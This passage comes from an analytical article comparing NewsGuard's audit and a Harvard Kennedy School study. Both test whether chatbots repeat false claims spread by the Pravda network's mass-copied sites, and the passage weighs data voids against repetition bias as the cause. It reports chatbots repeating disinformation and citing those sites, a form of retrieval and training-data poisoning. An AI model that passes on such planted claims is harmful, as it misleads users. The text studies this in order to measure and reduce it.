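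The audit covered ChatGPT-4o, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok, Meta AI, Perplexity, Mistral's Le Chat, Inflection's Pi and You.com's assistant. NewsGuard chose 15 false claims that the network had spread, including that Ukraine's president had banned the social network Truth Social. For each claim, the testers wrote a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request from someone who wanted to spread it. Of the 450 answers, about 34% repeated the false claim, 48% debunked it and 18% gave no response on the subject. 56 of the answers, or about 12%, linked to Pravda articles.

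*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2025) reported much lower rates. The study tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 with 13 prompts. It found that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, usually with a warning that the claim was disputed or unverified.

The references appeared mostly in responses to questions about subjects that mainstream outlets had hardly covered. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the main cause was probably data voids (subjects on which a search finds few reliable pages) rather than successful manipulation of the models. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts.

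The two studies differ much less on how often chatbots referred to Pravda pages (12% and 8%) than on how often they repeated false claims (34% and 5%), so much of the disagreement may come from the prompts and the scoring. A third of NewsGuard's prompts asked for help with spreading a claim, and another third were worded as if it were true. At least 95 of the roughly 151 answers that repeated a claim contained no link to the network. In those answers, the chatbot may have used a page without linking to it, or may simply have accepted what the user said.

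The lower figure, 5%, is also uncertain because it comes from only 13 prompts. Each prompt supplied 7.7% of the answers, so a single prompt that produced disinformation about two-thirds of the time could explain the entire 5%. A few more prompts about obscure subjects could have raised the rate considerably.

### Why these audits cannot isolate repetition

Controlled experiments show that adding a second copy of one of two conflicting claims can change which one a model chooses. An audit of deployed chatbots can't show whether repetition affected an answer, because the testers don't control the search results and often can't see all of them.

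Suppose a chatbot retrieves five pages about an obscure claim, and all five are Pravda copies. A false answer could come from repetition bias or from a data void, meaning that no page contradicts the claim. Removing four copies should make the false answer less common if repetition is the cause, but should make little difference if the cause is a data void. In that case, adding one accurate page should help.

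Copies could also affect the search program without affecting the model. A large network of sites may be more likely to have at least one page that ranks highly. The chatbot might then receive a single Pravda page, with no duplicates in the prompt, and repeat it. Grouping copies before they reach the model would not fix this, but ranking unreliable sites lower might.

A model could also repeat the claim without searching if it had learned the claim from many copies in its training data. Running the same questions with search switched off would help identify such cases, although the developer may have changed the model or its filters between the two tests.

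The audits also measure accuracy, not faithfulness, since a chatbot that retrieves only a Pravda page and reports its false claim as fact is still faithful to its source. To tell whether repetition caused such an answer, researchers would need to save the retrieved pages and rerun the same model on them without the copies.
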